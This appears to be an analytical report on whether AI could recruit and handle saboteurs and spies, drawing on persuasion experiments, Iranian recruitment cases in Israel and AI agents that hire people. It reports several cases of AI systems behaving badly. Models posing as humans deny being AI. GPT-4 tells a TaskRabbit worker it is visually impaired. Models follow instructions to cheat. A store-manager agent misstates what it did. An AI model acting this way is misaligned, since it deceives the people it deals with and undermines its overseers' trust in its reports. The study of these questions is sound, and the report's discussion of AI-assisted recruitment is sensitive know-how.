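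The Finnish judges were trying to spot the AI and still failed, perhaps because they faced a newer model and had only its written answers to judge by. The software matched the length of those answers to the human's and showed both at the same time, so timing gave no clue. Someone who texts a partner for a week can also notice that the partner is always available and never in a bad mood.

### Asking the recruiter if he is a bot

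A suspicious candidate can ask whether the recruiter is an AI. Gressel and colleagues put such questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 300 times, after instructing the models to pose as humans, and none disclosed that it was an AI. The researchers have since repeated the test with newer models, according to Greenberg. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still never disclosed it. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did so when the questioner objected that the deception was unethical and told them to confess. But when the questioner only asked whether they were bots, ChatGPT disclosed it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did.

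Anthropic told Greenberg that it now tests each new model on simulated romance scams, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 percent of cases. The researchers think this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, rather than just the friendly stage. Friendly conversation is hard to police because nothing in it looks wrong. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial scam conversations from that stage through three commercial filters, and everything the filters flagged was innocent. A recruiter's small talk would probably pass too, but an offer of money for arson should be much easier to spot.

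Discovering that a contact is a chatbot does not always end the relationship, because people become attached to software that they know is software. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's some 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

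These users had knowingly chosen an AI companion, but someone who learns that his new friend from Latvia is a program may feel humiliated and go to the police. Even a person attached enough to a chatbot to be miserable at losing it can refuse to break the law for it.

Someone who only wants the money may not care whether the recruiter is a machine. Candidates who wrote to Privet Bot had good reason to expect one. As bots become more common, suspicion will do the most harm to recruiters who pretend to be a friend or a lover, including human recruiters, whom people may mistake for bots. In the Finnish test, the judges who failed to identify the machine had mistaken a real person for it.

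### Requests for a call

A candidate who does not trust text can ask to hear a voice or see a face. Machines are less convincing in speech than in writing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to spoken dialogues correctly judged whether they were hearing a human or a machine about 73 percent of the time. AI systems given the same task averaged 45 percent, and the best reached 63 percent, so a candidate's own judgment is more reliable than an automated detector. Voice systems are improving quickly and may not remain less convincing than text.

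On video, the common solution is for a real person to use face-swapping software. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI described brief "verification" calls made this way. One insider belonged to an all-male team posing as soldiers, who went to a particular laptop whenever a victim wanted to see them. The software gave them all the same face, so several men could share one persona. The dating-app studio instead hired people to take the calls undisguised. In both cases, models wrote much of the text, but live calls still took up a worker's time.

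This is less of a problem for a recruiter of saboteurs than for a romance scammer. A lover who refuses to appear on camera looks like a fraud, but a man paying for arson has an obvious reason to hide his face. In OCCRP's chat, the recruiter was the one who demanded proof of identity. A recruiter posing as the candidate's own police force would face more awkward questions, because real officers have names, offices and telephone numbers that the candidate can check.

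### Longer relationships

Real romance scams can last for months, and so can the development of a spy. Over that time a model's persona may drift, meaning that its history, opinions or manner gradually change until they no longer fit together. A seven-day experiment provides little evidence about this. Even a low weekly risk of discovery could also add up over several months. If one volunteer in 22 discovered the truth each week, as happened in the experiment, about 45 percent would have discovered it after 13 weeks. A single detection is far too little data for a forecast, however, and the risk might well fall once people had come to trust their partner.

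Human teams have trouble with continuity too. Scam compounds routinely pass a victim from one worker to another, and 127 of the 145 insiders described such handovers. A model with a good record of earlier chats might keep a persona more consistent than several workers sharing an account. Models can now handle much longer texts than they could in early 2025, so forgetting should be less of a problem than it was for Gressel and colleagues.

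### How much development a disposable recruit needs

Many recorded cases, including Jan Pol's and Privet Bot's, skip development almost entirely. Someone already willing to burn a car for $1,500 doesn't need a week of sympathetic conversation, which would mainly give him time to change his mind.

Recruiters may also skip development because they lack the time. A recruiter who answers 150 messages a day can't have a personal conversation with every candidate. With a model, those conversations would take almost none of the recruiter's time, and some candidates who now drop out after seeing the price list might stay if someone talked to them. Patient conversation could also bring in people who would never answer such an advertisement, such as the teenagers whom Ukrainian operatives allegedly befriended through a dating bot. The known cases can't show how many such people there are, because they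 date from a time when development took up much of a human recruiter's time.

Developing trust is most useful with the recruits and intermediaries whom the service wants to keep. A model that messages them regularly and refers to earlier conversations might give them a reason to keep replying. But handlers already have a simpler method, which is to set a trivial task and pay for it. Payment gives the recruit better evidence of the handler's reliability than any message could.

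## Getting a person to agree to act

Recruitment, in the narrow sense, is the moment a person accepts a task. For a disposable recruit, it may be a one-word reply to a price list. Mulligan calls persuasion a core skill for case officers, who must talk someone into a meeting, then into becoming a source, and later into continuing. But a recruiter who hires a stranger for one night needs that person to agree only once.

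Agreeing in a chat costs nothing, however, and a recruit who has said yes can still stay at home. What matters to the service is whether he acts. Persuasion research measures four different outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- A changed opinion: after a conversation, someone rates an idea more favourably.
- A stated intention: someone says they would do something.
- A harmless act: someone signs a petition or gives away part of a small bonus.
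- A costly or illegal act: someone does a thing that could cost them their savings, their job or their freedom.

Arson belongs in the last group, and nearly all the experiments concern the other three.

### Changing opinions

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 percent of the time, leaving out ties, when it had those facts, but it had no clear advantage without them.

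That result suggested that profiling people makes a model much more persuasive. Mulligan cites the study to support his idea that AI could tailor a case officer's approach to each source. But in September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error, and the corrected difference between GPT-4 with the personal facts and GPT-4 without them could be due to chance (p = 0.07; Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*).

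A far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that tailoring adds little. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Using personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. Models told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Additional training for persuasion also helped, and made one small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A service for changing opinions would therefore not need a leading company's model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

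These experiments tested whether personal information makes political arguments more persuasive. A recruiter who learns that a man is in debt is more likely to use that to decide whether to contact him and what to offer than to tailor an argument to him.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether models or humans are more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation in results to context, such as the subject under discussion. The newest comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), clearly favours the models. It compared recent models with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on paid time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.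 The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. No individual persuader in the debater experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions practising against it. A Telegram account that answers every message with 300 words in under a second will not pass as a person for long, so an AI posing as one would have to give up most of its advantage. It would still argue about as well as a champion debater, in as many chats as the service could pay for.

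Most of the change in opinion also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would matter little to a recruiter who needs someone for one night, but a recruiter who relies on a person's beliefs for years would have to keep renewing them.

### Petitions, donations and investments

Changing someone's opinion does not necessarily get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both outcomes among 14,779 British adults. In conversations of about seven minutes, AI models urged participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The share who signed was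 higher than among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Of the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the fact-heavy one was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects. But they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. With eight versions, any correlation below about 0.7 would fail the usual test of statistical significance.

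In their study, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did. The AI was getting sympathisers to do something they had not yet done. Someone who answers an advertisement for easy money resembles those sympathisers in that he already wants what the recruiter is offering. A model might therefore get more such people to complete a small first task without changing their beliefs.

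AI can also outdo professionals at getting people to give up money, at least small amounts. In their last experiment with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

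Success with one kind of request doesn't reliably predict success with another. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They compared people who talked to the model with people who read one-sided information cards. In conversations about public policy, the model made people more likely to say they would sign a petition, but not detectably more likely to donate. In conversations about investments, it made them more likely to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy, but not more likely to ask to speak to a financial adviser. In conversations about health supplements, it changed some people's preferences without detectably affecting what they agreed to do.

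Instructing the model to manipulate people mostly made little difference to what they believed and did, although it used manipulative tactics more often. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or a false promise, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal. Counting manipulative messages in a recruiter's chat would therefore not show how effective the recruiter was.

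### Cheating for small sums

Signing a petition breaks no rule, and the experiments that come closest to wrongdoing test whether people will lie for money. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result, with pay rising from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. Most of them first read advice written by either another person or GPT-J, an early open model. The study built on *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), which had a similar design but used the older GPT-2 and had people roll in pairs.

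In the 2023 experiment, advice that encouraged lying made people more dishonest, but advice that encouraged honesty had no effect. The model's advice affected people much as human advice did, whether or not they knew a machine had written it.

A plausible explanation is that the advice gave people who were tempted to lie an excuse, because they could tell themselves that someone else had suggested it. People who meant to be honest didn't need one. Supplying an excuse takes little skill, since GPT-J matched the human advisers despite being far weaker than today's models. If recruits mostly need an excuse, a more capable model may not recruit many more of them than a crude message would.

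Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which people instruct machines. When participants reported their own die rolls, about 95 percent were honest. When they could set software a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. The finding is more relevant to intelligence officers than to recruits, because an officer who would hesitate to tell a teenager to start a fire might find it easier to give software a general aim and not ask how the software achieves it.

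The same researchers gave both people and models written instructions to cheat. People carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Without special safeguards, the models carried out about 60 to 95 percent, depending on the task. Human recruiters sometimes have scruples too, and replacing them with software would remove whatever restraint those scruples provide. The results for people also show that many will refuse a stranger's dishonest request even when it is trivial.

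### From pennies to prison

The sums in these experiments were small. Someone who lied about every roll in the delegation experiments could gain 25 cents. In the advice experiment, a lie could earn at most £2.50, and the researchers paid only one participant in ten for the rolls. Participants also didn't risk arrest and years in prison, as a saboteur does.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the results are hard to apply to other acts. Suppose people's readiness to do something follows a bell curve, everyone above a certain threshold does it, and a persuasive conversation raises everyone's readiness by half a standard deviation (the standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average). If half of them would have signed a petition anyway, the conversation raises the share who sign to 69 percent. This 19-point gain is close to the larger effect in the petition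 experiments.

If one person in 1,000 would burn a vehicle for a stranger, the same push would raise the number to about five in 1,000. The recruiter would then have nearly five times as many arsonists, but most experiments would be too small to detect the increase, which is less than half a percentage point.

This result holds only if a conversation pushes people as hard towards a crime as towards signing a petition. A few friendly minutes may overcome laziness but have no effect on fear of prison, in which case the number stays at one in 1,000. The experiments cannot show which is closer to the truth, and researchers cannot run the obvious test because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible.

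### Paying instead of persuading

Instead of persuading people, recruiters can pay them, give them a false description of the task, or threaten them. Persuasion tries to change how someone feels about a choice, whereas payment and threats change the choice itself, and a false description changes what the person believes it to be.

Payment is the most common inducement in the European cases. Recruiters usually promise the money before the job and pay afterwards, if they pay at all, so the recruit has to decide whether to believe them. A model can't make the money worth more by conversing better, but it might make the promise more convincing by answering his doubts patiently. The improvement would probably be small, because recruits in the known cases believed curt strangers, who then cheated some of them.

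The Russian army's recruitment agencies provide a useful comparison, because their staff sell a dangerous contract over the same app. In July 2026 the German reporter Julius Fitzke posed on Telegram as a poorly educated man in debt who was interested in joining up. He also obtained one agency's internal training files by posing as a job applicant. van Ess and Fitzke (2026), in *Inside Russia's Recruiting Machine with AI & OSINT*, describe what happened. (The AI in the title refers to the reporter's own tools.)

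A recruiter replied to the man within 16 minutes by voice message, in a pleasant, businesslike tone. She offered him a free ticket to the region where he would sign the contract, a free hotel during the medical checks and free meals until he signed. When he asked whether his wife could serve with him, she said the army had approved no women in the previous three months. After signing, a recruit can expect two weeks to a month of training before he goes to the front.

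A language model could have written nearly everything she said, and a synthetic voice could have read it aloud. Neither could have supplied the ticket, the hotel or the army's wages, which were probably more persuasive than her manner.

The agencies pay recruiters a lot for each person who signs an army contract. One advertises at least 500,000 roubles (about €5,300) per candidate, whereas the saboteurs' recruiters in Vot Tak's investigation offered only $100 for each new person. The army rate may be higher because persuading someone to go to war takes a lot of work, or because every Russian region has a quota of contracts to fill. In either case, software that handled the conversations could save far more money per person in army recruitment than in sabotage.

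The comparison has limits, because Fitzke's account concerns soldiers, who commit themselves by signing. An agency can earn its fee as soon as they sign. A saboteur's agreement doesn't bind him, so his recruiter gains little from a conversation that persuades him to set a fire if he never sets it.

### Describing the task falsely

Army recruiters use deception as well as money. In a guide to recruiting foreigners, a Moscow agency tells staff not to mention the army or the war, and to speak of "guarding border regions" instead. Some of the couriers in the 2024 parcel plot say they did not know what they were carrying. If that is true, the deception went further there than in the army recruitment.

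A recruiter who lies to a courier about the job only has to get him to agree to something he thinks is harmless. The petition and donation experiments are weak evidence about whether a model could persuade someone to commit arson, but they are reasonably good evidence about requests that look innocent. If a model can get strangers to sign petitions, it can probably get some of them to agree to an errand.

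The main doubt is whether AI can persuade people to do things that take effort. In one of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants raise money for the cause by clicking up to 100 times. A conversation with the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the gain was not statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. Delivering a parcel takes much more effort than clicking. A recruiter can compensate by offering a modest fee, which needs no explanation if the job looks like ordinary courier work.

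Models are also good at getting people to accept falsehoods. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran an experiment with 1,242 people, some of whom took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Many of the quiz takers had a chat partner who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) or a person who could earn money by persuading them.

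People chose the wrong answer 45.7 percent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4 percent when a human did. Some would have got those questions wrong anyway, so it is fairer to compare them with people who took the quiz alone, who got 70.2 percent right. Accuracy fell to 62.4 percent with deceptive humans and to 55.1 percent with deceptive Claude, about twice as large a drop.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question. After quiz takers had been confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its lead 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. There was no such drop for human persuaders, although nobody had told the quiz takers whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers suggest that people learned to discount the model after seeing that it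 was unreliable. Claude's arguments were also more repetitive in style, which may have made its tactics easier to recognise.

This is a problem for a recruiter whose story has to stay believable through days of questions. But the quiz takers often knew enough to recognise a wrong answer, and a courier usually knows much less about the parcel. People are poor at spotting falsehoods about unfamiliar subjects. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). A courier is most likely to notice a lie about something he understands, as Kovacs did when he wondered why nobody had used the post.

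AI should add more to recruitment by deception than to recruitment by payment. A recruiter can send a price list in one message, but a false story may require a separate conversation with every recruit who asks about it. Those conversations used to make deception labor-intensive on a large scale, and a model can reduce that work.

### Threats

Coercion works by leaving a person with no acceptable alternative. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish it from manipulation, which bypasses a person's ability to reason, but they did not test coercion. In their policy conversations, appeals to fear were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. We can infer little about coercion from that result, because a warning about a government policy is too different from a threat of arrest.

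A model can easily write a threatening message, but the threat works only if the recipient believes the sender can carry it out. Real leverage, such as evidence of a crime the recipient has committed, has to come from outside the conversation. Ukraine and Russia accuse each other of using fake police officers, who have no such leverage because the criminal case they describe does not exist. They rely on a false story, so a model could help them just as it could help someone deceiving a courier.

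Unlike the courier, someone who believes he is under investigation has an obvious reason to contact a lawyer or the real police. Software that sent such threats to thousands of people would give each of them that reason.

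## Handling a recruit: tasks, payment and control

Handling a recruit means giving him tasks, checking that he has done them, paying him, keeping him calm and willing, and eventually ending the contact. Software can already write nearly all the messages this involves. It is less clear that software can tell whether a recruit has earned his money or judge what to ask of him next.

### Iranian recruitment in Israel

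Israeli indictments list tasks, payments and refusals one by one, so they reveal more about handling than most European cases do. CNN counted at least 60 Israelis indicted for spying for Iran between 2023 and May 2026 (IBTimes UK, *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*), and Haaretz counted at least 70 arrests (New Lines Magazine, *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran*, June 2026).

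Recruitment attempts have grown much faster than prosecutions. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, says attempts rose by 400 percent in 2024 and by another 400 percent in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Taken literally, that means 25 times as many attempts in 2025 as in 2023, yet prosecutors indicted only about 25 people in 2025. Most attempts presumably failed, though some may have succeeded undetected.

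Most known recruits are young and short of money. The Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy* covers 31 plots involving more than 45 Israelis aged 13 to 73, over half of them in their teens or twenties. Haaretz found that nearly all the suspects came from poor or marginalised backgrounds and that none seemed to be motivated by ideology. It also called most of them "clueless" about whom they served, which is hard to reconcile with the indictments. But there are many exceptions. The defendants include a religious student, immigrants from Azerbaijan and career officers, according to Ynetnews' *Small jobs, quick cash*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Iran has recently tried harder to recruit better-placed people and has succeeded with low-ranking soldiers.

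The first tasks are often almost meaningless. A handler asked one young man to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it, and another to film a hotel lobby. A task like this costs little and shows whether the recruit follows instructions.

Handlers can move quickly to serious requests. All Israel News' *Over the past two years, Tehran tried to build a spy ring* describes a 2025 case in which a handler posing as a left-wing protester asked two young men to write messages criticising the government and film themselves burning them. They then allegedly filmed hospitals and shopping centres for nearly $300 each. Israel's Channel 12 reported that they also agreed to train abroad to assassinate a scientist, for a promised $60,000. All of this took less than seven weeks, after which police arrested them. Ynetnews' *Israelis face espionage charges of spying for Iran, in court indictment* reports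 that a lawyer for one of the men denied the charges.

Handlers can also manage people through other recruits. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* describes an indictment of 6 December 2026 against five people aged 19 to 22, who allegedly took assignments from a Telegram account called "Advokat auto". An acquaintance in Ukraine had offered the first of them work watching suspected thieves and unfaithful partners. The first recruit brought in a soldier, who brought in two more. The first recruit allegedly received $400 in cryptocurrency for watching a security researcher's home, and the handler promised another $3,000 if he and his girlfriend found the researcher.

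### Whether the handlers moved too fast

Israeli authorities think the Iranian handlers were too impatient, according to All Israel News. The handlers moved quickly from asking for graffiti and photographs to asking for attacks and assassinations, and most recruits balked. The Washington Institute found that some murder plots were under way as soon as nine days after recruitment, and none of them succeeded. One handler allegedly offered a reservist about $33,000 to kill his commander, but the reservist did not do it. Israel's own intelligence service was far more patient. According to ProPublica, it spent more than a year planning its 2025 attack inside Iran, which used recruits from Iran and neighbouring countries.

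But speed may not have been the problem. Someone willing to photograph a street for money may never be willing to kill, no matter how long the handler waits. The Washington Institute describes a cell of recruits of Azeri descent who spied for about two years before the authorities found them. They had plenty of practice by then, but were exposed by moving on from military sites to watching a senior military figure whom their handlers wanted dead.

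Waiting also carries a risk, because police can catch a recruit at any time. Suppose, for illustration, that they catch one in ten of the remaining recruits during each small task. After five tasks, about 59 percent (0.9⁵) would still be free, so the handler would have lost about four in ten before asking for anything serious.

The authorities' judgement also rests mostly on the recruits they caught. If some handlers were more patient and their recruits are still free, those cases are missing from the evidence. The small tasks may also have been useful in themselves. The authorities say that Iran got better information about some sites by combining reports from several recruits, and Iranian missiles later hit some of the places the recruits had filmed. However, these included Haifa's port and an air force base, whose locations were already well known.

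### AI agents as employers

To do a handler's job, software would need to be able to manage people. The first well-known test of this was in 2023, when the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had GPT-4 hire a worker through the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The model needed someone to open an account for it on a website protected by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. When the worker asked, half-joking, whether he was talking to a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

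*The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, describes a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker with a lot of human help. The researchers told the model to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card. One of them carried out its browsing commands by hand. When the model got stuck, he replaced its reasoning with a hint to ask the worker for more help. GPT-4 then gave the worker five stars and a 10 percent tip before it had managed to log in to the new account. By the time it tried again, the CAPTCHA puzzle had expired, and the researchers stopped. The test showed that a model could instruct, deceive and pay a stranger, but not that it could get a job finished by itself.

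By 2026 AI agents could browse the web themselves, and RentAHuman had given them a marketplace for hiring people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 people signed up. But when Mehta and Deshkumar collected their 303 job posts in February 2026, workers had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places on offer. That is about 2.4 percent, though another calculation in the same study gives 0.8 percent. Employers had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those had no recorded worker. The site was only about two weeks old, so the figures may have improved since. People rather than AI agents had probably posted most of the jobs.

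Mehta and Deshkumar found that some of the jobs were abusive, including posts seeking fraudulent accounts, people to impersonate someone in job interviews, and in-person reconnaissance. The platform did not screen for these, although seven simple rules would have flagged 52 posts, only one of them wrongly. In one group of seven posts, software assigned workers to phone a public library and send the answers to an address where another program could read them, apparently without anyone checking. This comes close to an automated handler, since software both set the task and collected the result. But the result was a few facts from a phone call, which are much easier for a program to process than evidence of a fire.

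Andon Labs, a company that tests AI on real-world jobs, has let AI agents run businesses with regular staff. At its café, an agent advertised for a barista, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which also hired the staff. Andon Labs formally employs these workers and guarantees their pay.

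Luna was much better at hiring people than at managing them. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not tell candidates in interviews that their boss would be an AI. It also forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, but found someone at the last minute. The OECD incident summary *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time Accounting Today published *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

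In August Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy. Luna had warned the worker repeatedly, but it made a decision only after Andon Labs prompted it to review his record, and people then carried out the dismissal. A colleague told Pirate Wires, in *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), that the work was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his AI supervisor "a damn near non-entity".

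Running a shop is harder than asking someone for a photograph, so these failures don't rule out an AI handler for small tasks. But Luna had advantages that a handler would lack, because its workers had legal jobs, regular wages and human managers to turn to when something went wrong.

### Whether a model would be more patient

A model could manage more recruits than a human handler without rushing any of them. It doesn't get bored, and with a good record of earlier chats it could take account of what each recruit had refused to do. According to The Jerusalem Post, a suspected Iranian handler told an undercover reporter from The Times that they were running several people in Britain at once. If that was true, the handler had to divide their attention among those recruits, which a model would not have to do.

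But the handlers may not have chosen the pace. The Shin Bet says Iranian officials saw one set of assassination plots as revenge for the killing of the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh, and officials who want revenge may not want to wait years for it. A model ordered to arrange a killing soon would have the same deadline as a human handler, and objections might be less likely.

The AI employers' behaviour suggests that software can be too lenient with recruits or too insistent. Luna tolerated 17 late arrivals. An agent called Adi offered a WIRED reporter $110 on RentAHuman to deliver flowers. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. A nervous recruit who got ten messages in a day might well block the sender.

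Neither agent had much sense of how hard to push a recruit, and an AI handler would not easily learn this from experience. The Israeli cases include no successful assassinations, so a model trained on them would have no examples of what works. It could learn which recruits keep doing small jobs, since the cases include many more of those. With the same goals and deadlines, a model would therefore probably misjudge how hard to push too, but it might do better if the service wanted only photographs and graffiti.

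### Proof that the job was done

A remote handler usually relies on photographs or video. In the December 2026 case, the recruits allegedly filmed a building, a marina and a naval base and sent the footage to their handler, who was dissatisfied with the video of the base. Current models can describe a video and compare it with public pictures of a place, so software could probably have rejected the footage too. Getting better footage still required a person. The soldier asked a woman he knew in Eilat to film the base again, but she recognised it and refused.

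Recruiters who look for people willing to break the law for money should also expect some of them to cheat their handlers. One Israeli defendant, who earned about $27 for each video of missile damage, once sent in pictures from a news programme. In a 2026 case, the recruiter first asked a 19-year-old whether he would do "illegal" tasks for money, according to The Jerusalem Post. The 19-year-old allegedly told his handler, falsely, that he served in military intelligence, and his 21-year-old recruit allegedly used AI to forge documents about secret Israeli and American plans to attack Iran.

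Language models and image generators help recruits who fake proof of a task at least as much as they help handlers. A recruit can make a convincing fake without leaving home, while the handler has to judge it from a distance. Recruits are most tempted to fake dangerous tasks, because they avoid the risk and still collect the fee.

Large attacks are easier to verify because they appear in the news, so a handler didn't need a video to know that Marywilska 44 had burned down. Smaller attacks are harder to verify. In April 2026 an online persona claimed to have burned the car of a senior Shin Bet officer and posted videos of the fire. Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) attributes the persona to Iran's intelligence ministry. The firm's analysts judged that the car was very likely in Israel, but they did not confirm whose it was. A handler with only those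 videos would have had the same difficulty.

The ministry may not have cared much, because a video of a burning car can frighten Israelis and attract new recruits whoever owns the car. A recruiter who wants publicity can accept weak proof, but if the aim is to disable a particular railway signal or learn where an official lives, the wrong target makes the task worthless.

### Money and supplies

Payment looks like the easiest part of handling to automate. Israeli recruits usually received their money in cryptocurrency or through money changers, and software can send cryptocurrency without human help. GPT-4 had a debit card in 2023, and RentAHuman can hold an employer's payment until the job is done. Deciding who has earned payment is harder, because it depends on the same doubtful evidence.

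AI agents have also mishandled money. An AI-run vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom gave away a PlayStation, according to Accounting Today. A recruit would have an incentive to invent expenses, ask for an advance or claim that a payment never arrived. The handler can limit losses by paying small amounts after each task, as many human handlers do, but this works less well for large sums. One network of seven suspects reportedly received about $300,000, according to Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran*. Few intelligence services would let software pay out that much unsupervised.

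Some payments and supplies also have to move physically. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) describes an Israeli man whose alleged tasks included hiding money and burning vehicles. If one recruit hides cash for another, people have to deliver and collect it.

Recruits can often buy what they need themselves. Two of the defendants in the December 2026 case allegedly bought bags of chlorine and buried them on the handler's instructions. AI adds least to attacks that need specialised equipment, and these tend to be the most serious. In the 2024 parcel plot, software could have written to the couriers, but it could not have assembled the incendiary devices or handed over a parcel.

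### Fear, refusal and arrest

A recruit may become frightened after agreeing to a task, and software can answer him at any hour. Iranian recruitment channels, which also use a Telegram bot, already advertise "24/7 monitoring and support". Reassurance might be enough for someone worried about a small task, but software can't get him a lawyer, hide him from the police or take him out of the country. According to ProPublica, Israel's recruits in Iran had more substantial reasons to stay loyal, such as medical care for relatives or the chance to study abroad. A model could offer these, but only an organisation with people and money could provide them.

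It can also be hard to tell fear from bargaining. In the December case, a couple allegedly refused to photograph a balloon once they learned it was at a military base. Another defendant turned down a request to photograph an airport and told two co-defendants that this was clearly Iranian espionage. One of them allegedly replied that they should ask for more money. The refusals alone would not have shown a human handler or a model which recruits had scruples and which wanted more money.

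When encouragement fails, a service may turn to threats, which work better if the recruit believes someone can reach him in person. Moti Maman, an Israeli businessman arrested in 2024, had met Iranian intelligence officials in Iran. They allegedly told him to intimidate other Israelis who had not completed their missions, according to The Washington Institute. Text messages had evidently not been enough to make those recruits comply. An AI handler would also need someone like Maman, unless the service was willing to replace every recruit who stopped replying.

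Arrest is the largest risk for the recruit, and a handler in another country cannot remove it. The recruit's phone may also identify other recruits, especially if they worked in a group chat and had recruited one another. A human handler is usually safe abroad, and software cannot be imprisoned, so either is likely to expose a recruit to risks he would not take if he understood them.

Ending contact is simpler, because the handler can stop replying. Mehta and Deshkumar saw a lawful version of this on RentAHuman. One of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid him. An AI agent could abandon thousands of recruits this way without anyone having to think about them. But a recruit who did the work and wasn't paid has less reason to protect the handler, and may be more willing to tell the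 police what he knows.

### When a failure could provoke retaliation

A service that wants only graffiti and photographs may tolerate all these failures, just as it tolerates a low response rate to its messages. Israel Hayom's *This is how Iran recruited dozens of Israeli spies* argues that Iran treats its recruits as "disposable tools", and Saltzman writes that Iran cares more about their combined output than about the quality of any one recruit.

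The same service has good reason to be more careful with an attack that could start a war. Killing a prime minister or bringing down a cargo plane may provoke military retaliation, whether or not the government meant the attack to go so far. Deniability offers some protection. Phillip Smyth, an expert on Shia militias, told CNN that using outsiders lets Iran claim and deny responsibility for attacks in Europe at the same time. Blaming a malfunctioning AI agent would be less convincing, because the state would have built or hired it, given it a goal and paid for the attack.

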